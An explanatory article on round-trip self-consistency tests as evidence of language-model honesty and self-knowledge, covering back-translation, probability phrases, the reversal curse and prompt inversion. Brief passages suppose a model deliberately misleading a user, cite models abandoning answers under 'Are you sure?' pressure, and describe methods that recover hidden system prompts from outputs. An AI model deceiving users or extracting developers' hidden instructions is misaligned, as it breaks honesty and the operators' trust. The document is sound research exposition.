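# Round-trip self-consistency as a test of a language model's honesty and self-knowledge

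## What is a round-trip test, and why might it bear on honesty?

In a round-trip test, a language model transforms something and then tries to undo the transformation. The tester compares the result with the original, so no separate answer key is needed. A model might translate a text into another language and back, turn an equation into a word problem and then recover the equation, or rewrite a paragraph and then restore the original wording. The technique comes from machine translation, and researchers now also use it on computer code, office documents and descriptions of a model's own internal states.

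Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, ran a test of this kind on three small models: Phi-3, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model rephrased comments from the forum Reddit, and only rephrasings that an automatic measure judged close in meaning to the original were kept. Each model then had 100 attempts to recover the original text from each of its own rephrasings. The attempts were scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best of the 100 attempts averaged 0.08 for Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B and 0.11 for Mistral-7B. Rephrasings of human-written comments already scored 0.08 against their originals before any attempt to reverse them, so the models had recovered almost none of the original wording.

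This score alone does not show that the model was dishonest or lacks self-knowledge. A reader might suspect either one, because the model presented the new text as a rephrasing of the original but cannot reproduce the original. The rephrasing may simply have lost information needed to recover it. When GPT-4 rephrased "HELLO WORLD", it wrote "Greetings, Universe!", and no reader of the second phrase, however honest or self-aware, could tell that the first was in capitals.

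### The round trip in symbols

A forward step f transforms the starting item x into f(x), and a backward step g produces a reconstruction of x from f(x). The test compares the reconstruction, g(f(x)), with x. In most studies, f and g are the same model given different instructions.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) give a small example in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They gave 19 models a number from 0 to 100, standing for a probability, and asked for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase stood for. Here x is the original number, f(x) is the phrase, g(f(x)) is the number the model gives back, and the error is |x − g(f(x))|. If a model turns 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error is 5. Over 150 trials per model, GPT-5.5 had an average error of 4.49 points and Llama3-8B had one of 27.71. A model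 that always answered 50 would average 25. Some error is unavoidable because a few phrases cannot distinguish a hundred numbers. GPT-5.5 used only 15 different numbers in its replies, so its average error could not have been lower than 1.67 points.

The comparison is easy with numbers, but with texts the tester has to decide what counts as getting back to the start. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses a separate similarity function for each of 52 kinds of document, so a recipe that returns with 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g loses no marks, while one that returns with 800 g loses many. BLEU penalizes changes in wording much more heavily. Rivera Soto and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to undo rephrasings of human-written comments, and its best attempts averaged 0.11 on BLEU but 0.84 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Whether GPT-4 failed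 depends on whether the tester wanted the original wording back or only the meaning.

The backward step should run in a fresh context, meaning a new session in which the model cannot see what it wrote or read earlier. Otherwise, the model could simply copy the original. Laban and colleagues run every step in a separate session and justify this mainly by realism, since delegated work often passes between days and between people. The second session uses the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) as the first but has no record of it, so if the test fails, saying that the model "does not know what it did" cannot mean that it forgot something it could have remembered. The test checks whether the model's way of encoding fits its way of decoding.

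Even with a fresh context, a model can score perfectly without changing the original text. It could return the document unchanged at both steps, or add new material below the original and later delete it. Laban and colleagues ruled out edits that merely add text. They also had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual steps, and it found a full or partial attempt at the instruction in 93.8% of them. They still warn that a high score does not show that the forward edit was good, because a poor edit may be easy to reverse. A low score also does not identify which step went wrong.

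Having other models read a model's output can help show whether a failure arose in the writing or the reading. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had 16 models turn arithmetic expressions into word problems without mathematical symbols, then had every model try to recover the expressions from its own problems and from every other model's. GPT-5 recovered 91.3% of the expressions it had put into words itself. When none of the 16 readers could recover an expression, the researchers attributed the failure to the writer. By that count, at least 73.6% of all failures arose in the forward step, so most failures on this task are weak evidence about how well a model reads its own writing.

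### The family of consistency checks

The round-trip test is one of a group of tests that check a single model's behaviour for consistency, and none of them requires knowing the right answer.

| Check | What the model does | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Transforms an item, then reverses the change in a fresh context | The original item and the recovered one |
| Repeated sampling | Answers the same question several times | The answers with one another |
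| Generating then judging | Answers a question, then assesses that answer | The answer and the later verdict on it |
| Logically related questions | Answers questions whose answers constrain one another | The set of answers and the rules that should connect them |
| Explanation fed back | Explains an answer, then works from the explanation alone | The first answer and the one the explanation leads to |

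The literature uses "self-consistency" in several senses. Broadly, it means agreement among one model's outputs on the same question or logically related ones. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, notes that some researchers use it for a model's ability to reason deductively without contradicting itself. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) uses "self-consistency tree" for a structure of transformations paired with their inverses, which is a set of round trips. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a model uses a concept the same way when writing as when evaluating. One of its categories, the consistency of rationales, is close to feeding a model's explanation back to it. In a simple version of that check, a model rejects a loan application and gives its reasons, and the tester then shows a fresh session only the reasons and asks which decision they support.

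The study of probability words contains three of the checks, and their results do not always agree. Petridis and colleagues repeated each number five times, a form of repeated sampling. GPT-5.4 chose nearly the same phrase every time, while Gemma4 8B produced about three different phrases in five tries. Gemma4 8B still did better on the round trip than a constant guess of 50, because it often mapped its varying phrases back to roughly the right region. The researchers also tested opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" divide the scale between them, their numbers should add up to 100. The sum fell short by an average of 4.29 points across all the models and by 15 points in the human data, so people do not strictly meet this standard either.

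*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an honesty benchmark that tested nine models, found an even sharper split when models judged answers they had generated. When the researchers asked each model whether its own earlier answer was reasonable, Llama3-70b endorsed 94.4% of its answers, the highest share of any model. When they instead replied "Are you sure?" and suggested a random wrong answer, Llama3-70b kept its choice in only 33.6% of cases, the lowest share. A claim that a model "is consistent" therefore means little unless it specifies which check the model passed.

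### Truthfulness, honesty, self-knowledge and introspection

A failed check could be evidence of different faults in a model. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) call a statement truthful if it matches generally accepted facts, and honest if it matches what the model itself has learned.

Their example is a model whose training data listed Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. If the model tells a user that Lincoln was the first president, it is honest but wrong. It would probably give the same answer every time and approve that answer when asked to judge it, so it would score well on both repeated sampling and self-judging.

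Now suppose the same model tries to mislead the user by replying "George Washington". The statement is true, but the model is dishonest. A model can also say something true without having any belief about the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions asking who wrote a given scientific paper, choosing papers from 2023 that their models could not have known. A model that guesses a plausible name and happens to be right is truthful by luck.

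A model has self-knowledge when it holds accurate information about its own abilities, dispositions or states. For example, a model has self-knowledge if it predicts that it will get about 80% of history questions right, and does. The source of the information does not matter, so the model may have learned the figure from a published table of test results, as any outsider could.

Introspection is a narrower kind of self-knowledge, which a model gains through access to its own states that an outside observer lacks. This is often called privileged access. Suppose a researcher alters a model's internal state in a way that leaves no trace in the conversation, and the model correctly reports the change. That report would be a candidate for introspection, whereas a report based on the remembered table of test results would not.

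Passing a round trip does not require such access. In Suau and colleagues' word-problem experiment, having written the text gave GPT-5 no advantage over a good outside reader. GPT-5 recovered 91.3% of the expressions from its own word problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9% from the same problems.

### How consistency came to stand for honesty

If a model has a settled belief about something, understands each question about it, and always reports what it believes, its answers will agree however the questioner phrases the questions. If two answers disagree, at least one of these conditions does not hold. The model may have been dishonest, but it may also have misunderstood a question, had an unsettled belief, or had no belief at all.

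Parts of this reasoning appear in technical work that has little to do with lying. *RankAlign* (2025), which studies mismatches between the answers a model produces and those it endorses, starts from the expectation that models report their beliefs consistently even when the query changes. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally defines a similar idea, treating the probability that a model assigns to an answer being correct as the model's current "belief" (the paper's quotation marks). A model is consistent with a set of such beliefs if it accepts exactly the answers in the set when judging, and gives a non-zero probability to exactly those answers when writing. The stated motive is the expectation that a more consistent model will also be right more often.

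Chern and colleagues built consistency into the definition of honesty itself. Their benchmark divides honesty into three aspects:

- *Self-knowledge*: the model communicates what it can and cannot do.
- *Non-deceptiveness*: the model keeps to what it is internally aware of and does not lie.
- *Consistency*: the model does not waver because of irrelevant conditions.

Two of their four consistency tests are the self-judging question and the "Are you sure?" challenge. Of the other two, one changes the layout of the prompt and one shows the model worked examples in which the correct option is always (A). When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, these examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.67% and Llama2-7b's by 82.08%. The benchmark gives a model a lower honesty score for following such a pattern, whatever the reason. The researchers acknowledge that inconsistency might come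 from deliberate adjustment or from the limits of how these models generate text, and that their benchmark does not separate the two.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that existing definitions of honesty varied considerably. One required only that a model refrain from saying things it does not believe. Another required that it be able to put into words everything its internal states represent. A third used honesty as a broad term covering truthfulness, calibration (confidence that matches actual accuracy), self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. The survey defines honesty as self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge means that the model recognises what it knows and what it does not, and self-expression means that it faithfully conveys what it knows, whether from training or from its input.

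In their survey, Li and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as a result of shortcomings in self-expression, rather than making consistency a separate part of honesty. For example, a model may perform much worse after a small change of prompt, or shift its answer to suit the user's views. In the benchmark, consistency is itself a component of honesty, which an inconsistent model fails.

Each of the benchmark's four consistency tests asks the model a question and checks whether its answer, or its opinion of that answer, stays consistent. A round trip instead asks for a transformation and then its reverse, and the text in the middle may not assert anything the model could believe or disbelieve. Extending the link with honesty to round trips therefore requires a further assumption, that producing f(x) amounts to a claim about x. This assumption is natural when a model describes its own internal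 state, but harder to defend when it has only rephrased a stranger's Reddit comment.

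## Why do round trips fail when nothing is being hidden?

A candid model can fail a round trip. The forward step may lose information, or the reverse task may be harder than the original one. Training may have covered only one direction. A reasonable reconstruction can also fail by chance or under a strict scoring rule. A tester has to estimate how many failures these causes would produce before treating any failure as evidence about honesty or self-knowledge.

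### Information lost in the forward step

A many-to-one transformation sends different inputs to the same output. If a model turns both 68 and 72 into "likely", nobody who sees only "likely" can always name the right number. The best strategy is to answer with the input that most probably led to that output. The success rate of this strategy, averaged over all outputs, is the recovery ceiling:

ceiling = Σ_y P(y) · max_x P(x | y)

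Here P(y) is the probability that the forward step produces the output y, and P(x | y) is the probability that x was the input, given y. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, defined this quantity to measure how well an attacker could guess a secret in one try from a program's public output. If all inputs are equally likely and each input always gives the same output, the ceiling is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. A model that describes the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 with ten phrases has a ceiling of 10/101, so even a perfect decoder returns the exact number less than 10% of the time.

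This formula gives no credit for near misses. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general version, in which a "gain function" sets the value of each guess for each true input. The ceiling is then the best average score any decoder could achieve. Suppose ten phrases divide the scale from 0 to 100 into ten equal bands. The best decoder answers with the midpoint of each band, and the true number is equally likely to be any distance from 0 to 5 points away, so the average error is 2.5 points. The same forward step therefore looks far worse if the tester requires exact numbers than if the tester measures distance.

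Counting the lost information in bits does not settle how often exact recovery is possible. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides based on Smith's work, compares two programs that each process a secret number. For a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 equally likely values, the comparison works out as follows:

- The first program outputs the number unchanged if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1. On average it leaves about 13.8 bits unknown, but an observer can recover the exact number one time in eight.
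- The second program outputs only the last three bits. It leaves 13 bits unknown, slightly fewer, but an observer can recover the exact number only one time in 8,192.

A more skilled decoder in the backward step cannot raise the ceiling, because of the data-processing inequality. This theorem states that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source, or I(x; g(f(x))) ≤ I(x; f(x)), where I is the amount of information that two things share. A decoder can use knowledge about which inputs are common, but the ceiling already allows for that. If it knows that people write "Hello world" more often than "HELLO WORLD", it will guess the first and do well on average, but it will be wrong whenever the original was "HELLO WORLD". The inequality assumes that the decoder sees nothing of x except f(x), which is another reason to run the backward step in a fresh context.

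### Inverses that are harder to compute

A forward step can preserve all the information and still be hard to undo. Multiplying two prime numbers is easy, and the product determines both primes, so perfect recovery is possible in principle. Finding the primes from the product is much harder.

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained small language models on 100 million pairs of primes below 100,000, each written out with its product. One model read the primes first and learned to predict the product, though imperfectly. Another read everything in reverse order. The product gave it less than one of the roughly 13 bits needed to identify the larger prime. Once it also had the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, because that step requires only division.

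Cryptographers call a function one-way if it is easy to compute but no efficient method can find an input that produces a given output more than a negligible fraction of the time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a process that mathematicians believe to be one-way. The process starts with a row of on-or-off cells and repeatedly updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. When the row was updated eight times, the model could predict the last row from the first as well as is theoretically possible, but its predictions of the first row from the last stayed short of that limit.

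The researchers found a similar asymmetry in chess. Working out the final position from a list of moves only requires keeping track of the pieces, but working out the moves from the final position requires inference. Models with enough computation to learn more than surface patterns made worse predictions when the final position came before the moves.

The two directions differ far less in difficulty for ordinary prose. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models to predict text from left to right or from right to left, the backward model's final loss (average prediction error) was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. Predicting words in reverse is not the same as undoing a transformation, but a task being harder in one direction is a more plausible explanation for a failure on arithmetic or encryption than for a failure on plain rephrasing.

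By giving the decoder more help, a tester can tell whether the information was lost or the model failed to extract it. If a factoring program recovers the primes from their product, the information was there and the model could not extract it. If the forward step discarded the information, extra computation cannot recover it.

### Training in one direction

Training data can also favour one direction. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated by training GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. Some of the facts put the description before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given such a description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

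Berglund and colleagues also took facts that the model had learned with the name first, gave it the description, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct name. The correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the output gave no sign that the model knew the answer and was withholding it. They acknowledge that a model might have made the inference without showing it, since training teaches models to predict what people would write.

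"The Reversal Curse" found a weaker version of the effect in facts about real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. GPT-4's training may have lowered the second score by discouraging it from revealing information about individuals, but Llama-1 models, which had no such training, also identified parents much more reliably than children.

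Researchers have since found partial remedies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues noted that the problem persisted even after training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which they attributed to the rarity of most facts. They trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

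Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models given standard training had almost 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Models trained to fill in hidden words did better. On invented celebrity facts, Gemma-3 4B reached 45.0%, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the word or name that the reversed question asked for.

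Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for each fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart. In Gemma-3, a linear classifier given the difference between two states could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. This suggests that the models stored the two directions separately, although a more complex link between them remains possible. If the directions are stored separately, a model that answers correctly in both may have learned each as its own fact, so its success does not show that it can infer one from the other.

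Some reversed questions are invalid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid inverse. For example, "Dogs are mammals" does not imply "mammals are dogs". Even a correct inverse relation can have several answers. If a woman has three sons and the tester asks "Who is her son?", the model may not name the one the tester started with.

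The reversal curse explains only some failed round trips. Berglund and colleagues found that models could infer "B is A" when "A is B" appeared in the prompt. The decoder in a round trip usually has the transformed text in its prompt, so the curse matters only when the backward step depends on recalling a fact from training. For example, a model might replace a person's name with a description and later have to restore the name.

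### Chance and strict scoring

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so either half of a round trip can fail by chance. If each half independently succeeds 90% of the time, and the round trip needs both, it succeeds only 81% of the time. Repeating the test on the same item helps to separate random errors from systematic ones, because random errors should change from one attempt to the next.

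The scoring rule can matter even more. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, compared methods for recovering a hidden prompt from a model's output. One of these methods, Output2prompt, uses a separate model trained for the purpose. The researchers scored the same recoveries in several ways:

| Type of prompt | Exact matches | BLEU (0 to 100) | Similarity score (0 to 100) |
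|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 3.99% | 35.34 | 77.05 |
| System prompts (a developer's standing instructions) | 0% | 21.25 | 91.41 |

By exact match, recovering the system prompts failed completely. By similarity, it was more successful than recovering the users' prompts.

### Subtracting the unavoidable error

Petridis and colleagues' study of probability words shows how a tester can allow for lost information. They drew 30 numbers for each model and ran the round trip five times per number. They kept each provider's default settings, so chance could affect both steps.

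The researchers calculated a minimum error for each model, which they call the quantization floor. If a model gives back only k different numbers, its error is lowest when they are the midpoints of k equal bands, each 100/k points wide. The average distance from the midpoint is a quarter of the band's width, so the average error cannot be lower than 25/k. With ten bands, this gives the 2.5 points calculated earlier. Subtracting the floor from a model's actual error leaves the excess.

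They also tested whether each model's final answers depended on the starting numbers at all. They shuffled the pairing between starting numbers and answers 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled pairings whose average error was at least as low as that of the real pairing. Shuffling keeps the model's own set of answers, so a model gains nothing from a habit of answering 50.

| Model | Different numbers given back (k) | Floor | Average error | Excess | p-value |
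|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 | 3.16 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.32 | 5.19 | 3.87 | under 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 | 3.24 | under 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 4.97 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.79 | 6.74 | 4.95 | under 0.001 |
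| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 | 5.26 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.92 | 7.15 | 5.23 | under 0.001 |
| Gemma4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 | 6.14 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.09 | 8.27 | 7.18 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 | 7.31 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 | 10.72 | under 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 13.23 | under 0.001 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 19.44 | under 0.001 |
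| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 23.19 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 24.27 | under 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 23.89 | 0.102 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 25.63 | 0.009 |

Subtracting the floor changes the ranking of the best models. GPT-5.4 has the third-lowest error, but it gave back only nine different numbers, and its error above the floor is the smallest of all. The correction makes little difference for the weakest models. By this calculation, only 2.08 of Llama3-8B's 27.71 points of error are unavoidable.

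Testing 19 models creates 19 chances of a fluke, so the researchers required a p-value below about 0.0026. Seventeen models met this standard, including Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4 nano. Those two had larger errors than the 25 points that always answering 50 would give, but their answers still depended on the input. Llama3-8B passed only under a more lenient correction, and Mistral-7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance.

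The excess doesn't measure only inconsistency, because a model may also use badly placed numbers, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. The floor can also be too low, because it depends on k, which counts the numbers that come back, while the information is lost in the phrases. If a model uses ten phrases but reads each one sometimes as one number and sometimes as another, it could give back 20 different numbers. The floor would then be 1.25, even though the average error with ten phrases is at least 2.5.

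A more direct estimate would group the numbers by the phrase they led to and measure how far they lie from their group's median, which is the single answer with the lowest average error. This would need more than 150 trials, because a single number is its own median, so a phrase that appears only once would seem to lose no information.

The researchers traced GPT-5.4 nano's failure to the backward step. It chose phrases about as consistently as a typical model, but in a separate task that asked for explanations, it sometimes misread the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. The diagnosis is plausible but not conclusive, since a model could choose the same unsuitable phrase every time.

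Even a model with a low error may use words differently from its readers. On average, the models put "possible" at about 51, while people put it at about 37.

### Information in the model but not in the text

A model's output may lack information that the model still holds internally. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at every position in the text. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard text-generating models are almost certainly injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different activations at the last position.

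The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth in a strong sense, so it is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of landing in. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final activations. Training starts from random weights, which therefore fall outside that set, and the researchers show that ordinary training steps almost surely never move the weights into it.

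Two different prompts can produce the same activations if someone builds a model that gives two words exactly the same internal representation, or if the activations are rounded coarsely. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with the same final activation at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number of such pairs at 4 bits.

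Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations from about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matches. They wrote a program, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves on to the next token. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each.

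SipIt needs the activations from every position. The last activation alone is enough in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for using it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as finding the prompt efficiently, since the activations at all positions already determine it uniquely.

Recovering a prompt from the output text is much less successful. Ye and colleagues gave 2,000 prompts to GPT-2, then fed its outputs back to it to recover the prompts. The average BLEU score was 4.75 out of 100, or about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. This low score does not contradict the proof, which concerns activations. An output contains only the words the model generated, and different prompts can lead to the same words. "Paris" could answer "What is the capital of France?" or "Where is the Louvre?"

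The score of 4.75 probably also understates how much information the outputs contain. Output2prompt scored 35.34 on users' prompts, using outputs from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The scores are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and prompts. But any decoder's score is a lower bound on how well prompts can be recovered from those outputs, and a trained decoder can recover information that the original model fails to use. GPT-2's poor score therefore does not show how much information its outputs had lost, let alone that GPT-2 was concealing its prompts.

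### Finding the faulty half

A tester can find out which step is at fault by crossing two encoders with two decoders. Models A and B both perform the forward step on the same items. Each model then tries to recover the originals from both sets of outputs, always in a fresh context. The pass rates in this example are invented:

| | A decodes | B decodes |
|---|---|---|
| **A encodes** | 60% | 85% |
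| **B encodes** | 62% | 88% |

Using B instead of A as the decoder raises the pass rate by 25 or 26 points, while using B as the encoder raises it by only 2 or 3, so the problem is mainly A's decoding. B recovers 85% of the originals from A's outputs, so lost information cannot explain why A recovers only 60%. A also decodes B's outputs about as badly as its own, which suggests a general weakness in decoding rather than a special difficulty in understanding its own work.

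With 100 items per cell, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance, but a difference of 25 points is very unlikely to be. The tester should also ask B to guess the originals without the encoded text. If B often succeeds, its advantage may come from having learned what such items usually look like.

If all four pass rates were low, the design could not show whether both encoders had lost the information or both decoders were too weak to extract it. A stronger decoder or a larger panel of readers, like the 16 in Suau and colleagues' word-problem experiment, might settle the question.

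Suppose instead that A recovered 90% of the originals from its own outputs, while B did well with its own outputs but recovered only 40% from A's. A's encoding would then follow conventions that A can read but B can't. The ordinary round trip would miss this problem because A would pass easily, even though its outputs could be useless or misleading to anyone else.

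## What does translating out and back reveal about a translation?

Back-translation means translating a translated text back into its original language. It became a standard check in cross-cultural research, where psychologists often need a questionnaire in a language they cannot read. Richard Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970) established the method. One bilingual person translates the questionnaire, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the result with the original. In machine translation, back-translation also means making extra training data by pairing real sentences with machine translations of them, a technique Sennrich and colleagues (2016) popularised.

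When free translation websites appeared in the 1990s, many users tested them by translating a text into another language and back. They usually used the same program for both steps, whereas Brislin's procedure used two people.

### A bad translation can come back perfect

Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gave three reasons to distrust this test. A garbled result does not show which step failed. Even two good human translators would not reproduce the original word for word. And a bad translation can still return the original exactly, which is a false pass. For example, the website Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese, "melharuco para o tat", and then back into "tit for tat".

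To find out whether such cases average out over longer texts, Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free translation websites and back. Somers scored each of the 20 forward translations on its similarity to a human translation, and each round trip on its similarity to the original. The two sets of BLEU scores had a correlation of −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For two of the texts, the website with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. Somers then compared three easy texts, including *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, with three hard ones. The easy texts had better forward scores, but all six had similar round-trip scores.

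The results were more mixed than Somers's conclusion that the round trip was good for "absolutely nothing". A different measure of word overlap, the F-score, gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.59 in the two experiments, which Somers considered too weak to be useful but which are well above zero. Both measures also count matching words even when the sentence makes no sense. One round trip through German turned "All of us here are pleased" into "Everyone of which here delighted become us", and the full sentence still scored 0.59 on BLEU. Somers therefore wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings.

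### How errors cancel or disappear

Some false passes occur because the backward step reverses the mistake. When the older systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, which is easy to undo. Copying is even easier to undo. If a system leaves "Biotech" untranslated in a German sentence, the word comes back unchanged. A better system that writes "Biotechnologie" may get back "Biotechnology" and score lower.

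Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, argue that copying explains the early negative results. They built older, statistical translation systems for six language directions and ran them in two settings, one that copied unknown words into the translation and one that dropped them. With copying, the correlations between forward and round-trip BLEU scores ranged from −0.90 to −1.00, so worse translations had better round-trip scores. Without copying, every correlation was at least 0.99.

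The improvement looks smaller on Kendall's tau, which measures only how well two sets of scores agree on the order of items. Without copying, tau ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. The German-to-English results had a tau of 0.20 but a correlation of 1.00, which suggests that a few extreme scores produced the near-perfect correlation.

The backward step can also repair an error by guessing what the original said. Given a translation y, an ideal back-translator weighs each possible original x by

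P(x | y) ∝ P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) is how common the original sentence is, and P(y | x) is how likely that sentence is to be translated as y. If the translation has an unusual meaning, the backward step can choose a more common sentence that fits the translation less well. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, give the example of a translation that shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim" and a backward step that restores the full name.

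Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured this kind of repair with operator manuals for farm machinery. The test set contained 5,332 translated passages in 24 languages, each with one planted error, such as "300 hours" for "30 hours" or "should" for "must". A small language model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the passages back into English under an instruction not to correct anything. Oksanen then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on other manuals from the same manufacturer and repeated the test. These were the results when the planted error weakened "must" to "should" or "may":

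| In the back-translation | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The planted error was visible | 94% | 30% |
| The original wording had returned | 3% | 62% |
| Neither appeared | 3% | 8% |

For example, an Estonian passage with a planted "should" was translated back into English as "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." The fine-tuning data probably made this more likely. In 40% of the training pairs whose English version contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other version contained none, often because the instruction was phrased differently in that language. The model could therefore learn to write "must" regardless of the translation's wording.

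Detection of planted number errors fell only from 97% to 93%. The study covers one small model and one manufacturer, and it used a set of rules to decide whether each error was visible. Oksanen also checked a sample without knowing which version of the model had produced each item. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine examples from the original model and in none of the nine from the fine-tuned one.

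Training a model on the round trip carries a related risk. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that rewarding a model for recovering the original could in principle encourage nonsense in the intermediate translation.

### Ranking systems and judging sentences

Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used the human ratings that Somers had wanted. They translated ten English passages into Korean and back with Google Translate, and an English speaker rated the results. These ratings correlated at 0.65 with ratings of one-way translations. However, the one-way translations were from a human translator's Korean text into English. Both sets of ratings therefore depended on the same Korean-to-English step, so the correlation is little evidence of how well Google translated into Korean.

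Moon and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They used human ratings from a 2019 translation competition, which had 11 to 22 systems for each language direction, and translated the systems' outputs back with Google Translate. They compared BLEU with BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare meaning. The table shows average agreement with human ratings, measured by ordinary correlation for whole systems and by a form of Kendall's tau for single sentences.

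| Measure | Systems, into English | Systems, out of English | Sentences, into English | Sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, scored with BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Round trip, scored with BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Forward translation, compared with a human translation using BLEU | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Measuring meaning makes the round trip much more useful for comparing systems, but it remains weak for single sentences. A tau of 0.12 means that the round trip gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in about 56% of pairs, and a tau of 0.27 means about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. From German into English, the round trip did slightly worse than guessing.

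The averages for whole systems also hide large differences between languages. With BERTScore, the correlation was 0.95 from English into German but 0.07 from English into Chinese. Correlations generally fell towards zero, or below it, when the researchers compared only the best systems. Round-trip translation is therefore more reliable for separating good systems from bad ones than for choosing between two good ones.

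### The round trip as a benchmark for newer models

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, propose replacing popular tests of multilingual ability with round-trip translation. Many of these tests ask mathematics or general-knowledge questions in different languages, and the researchers argue that such questions mainly measure mathematical skill and knowledge.

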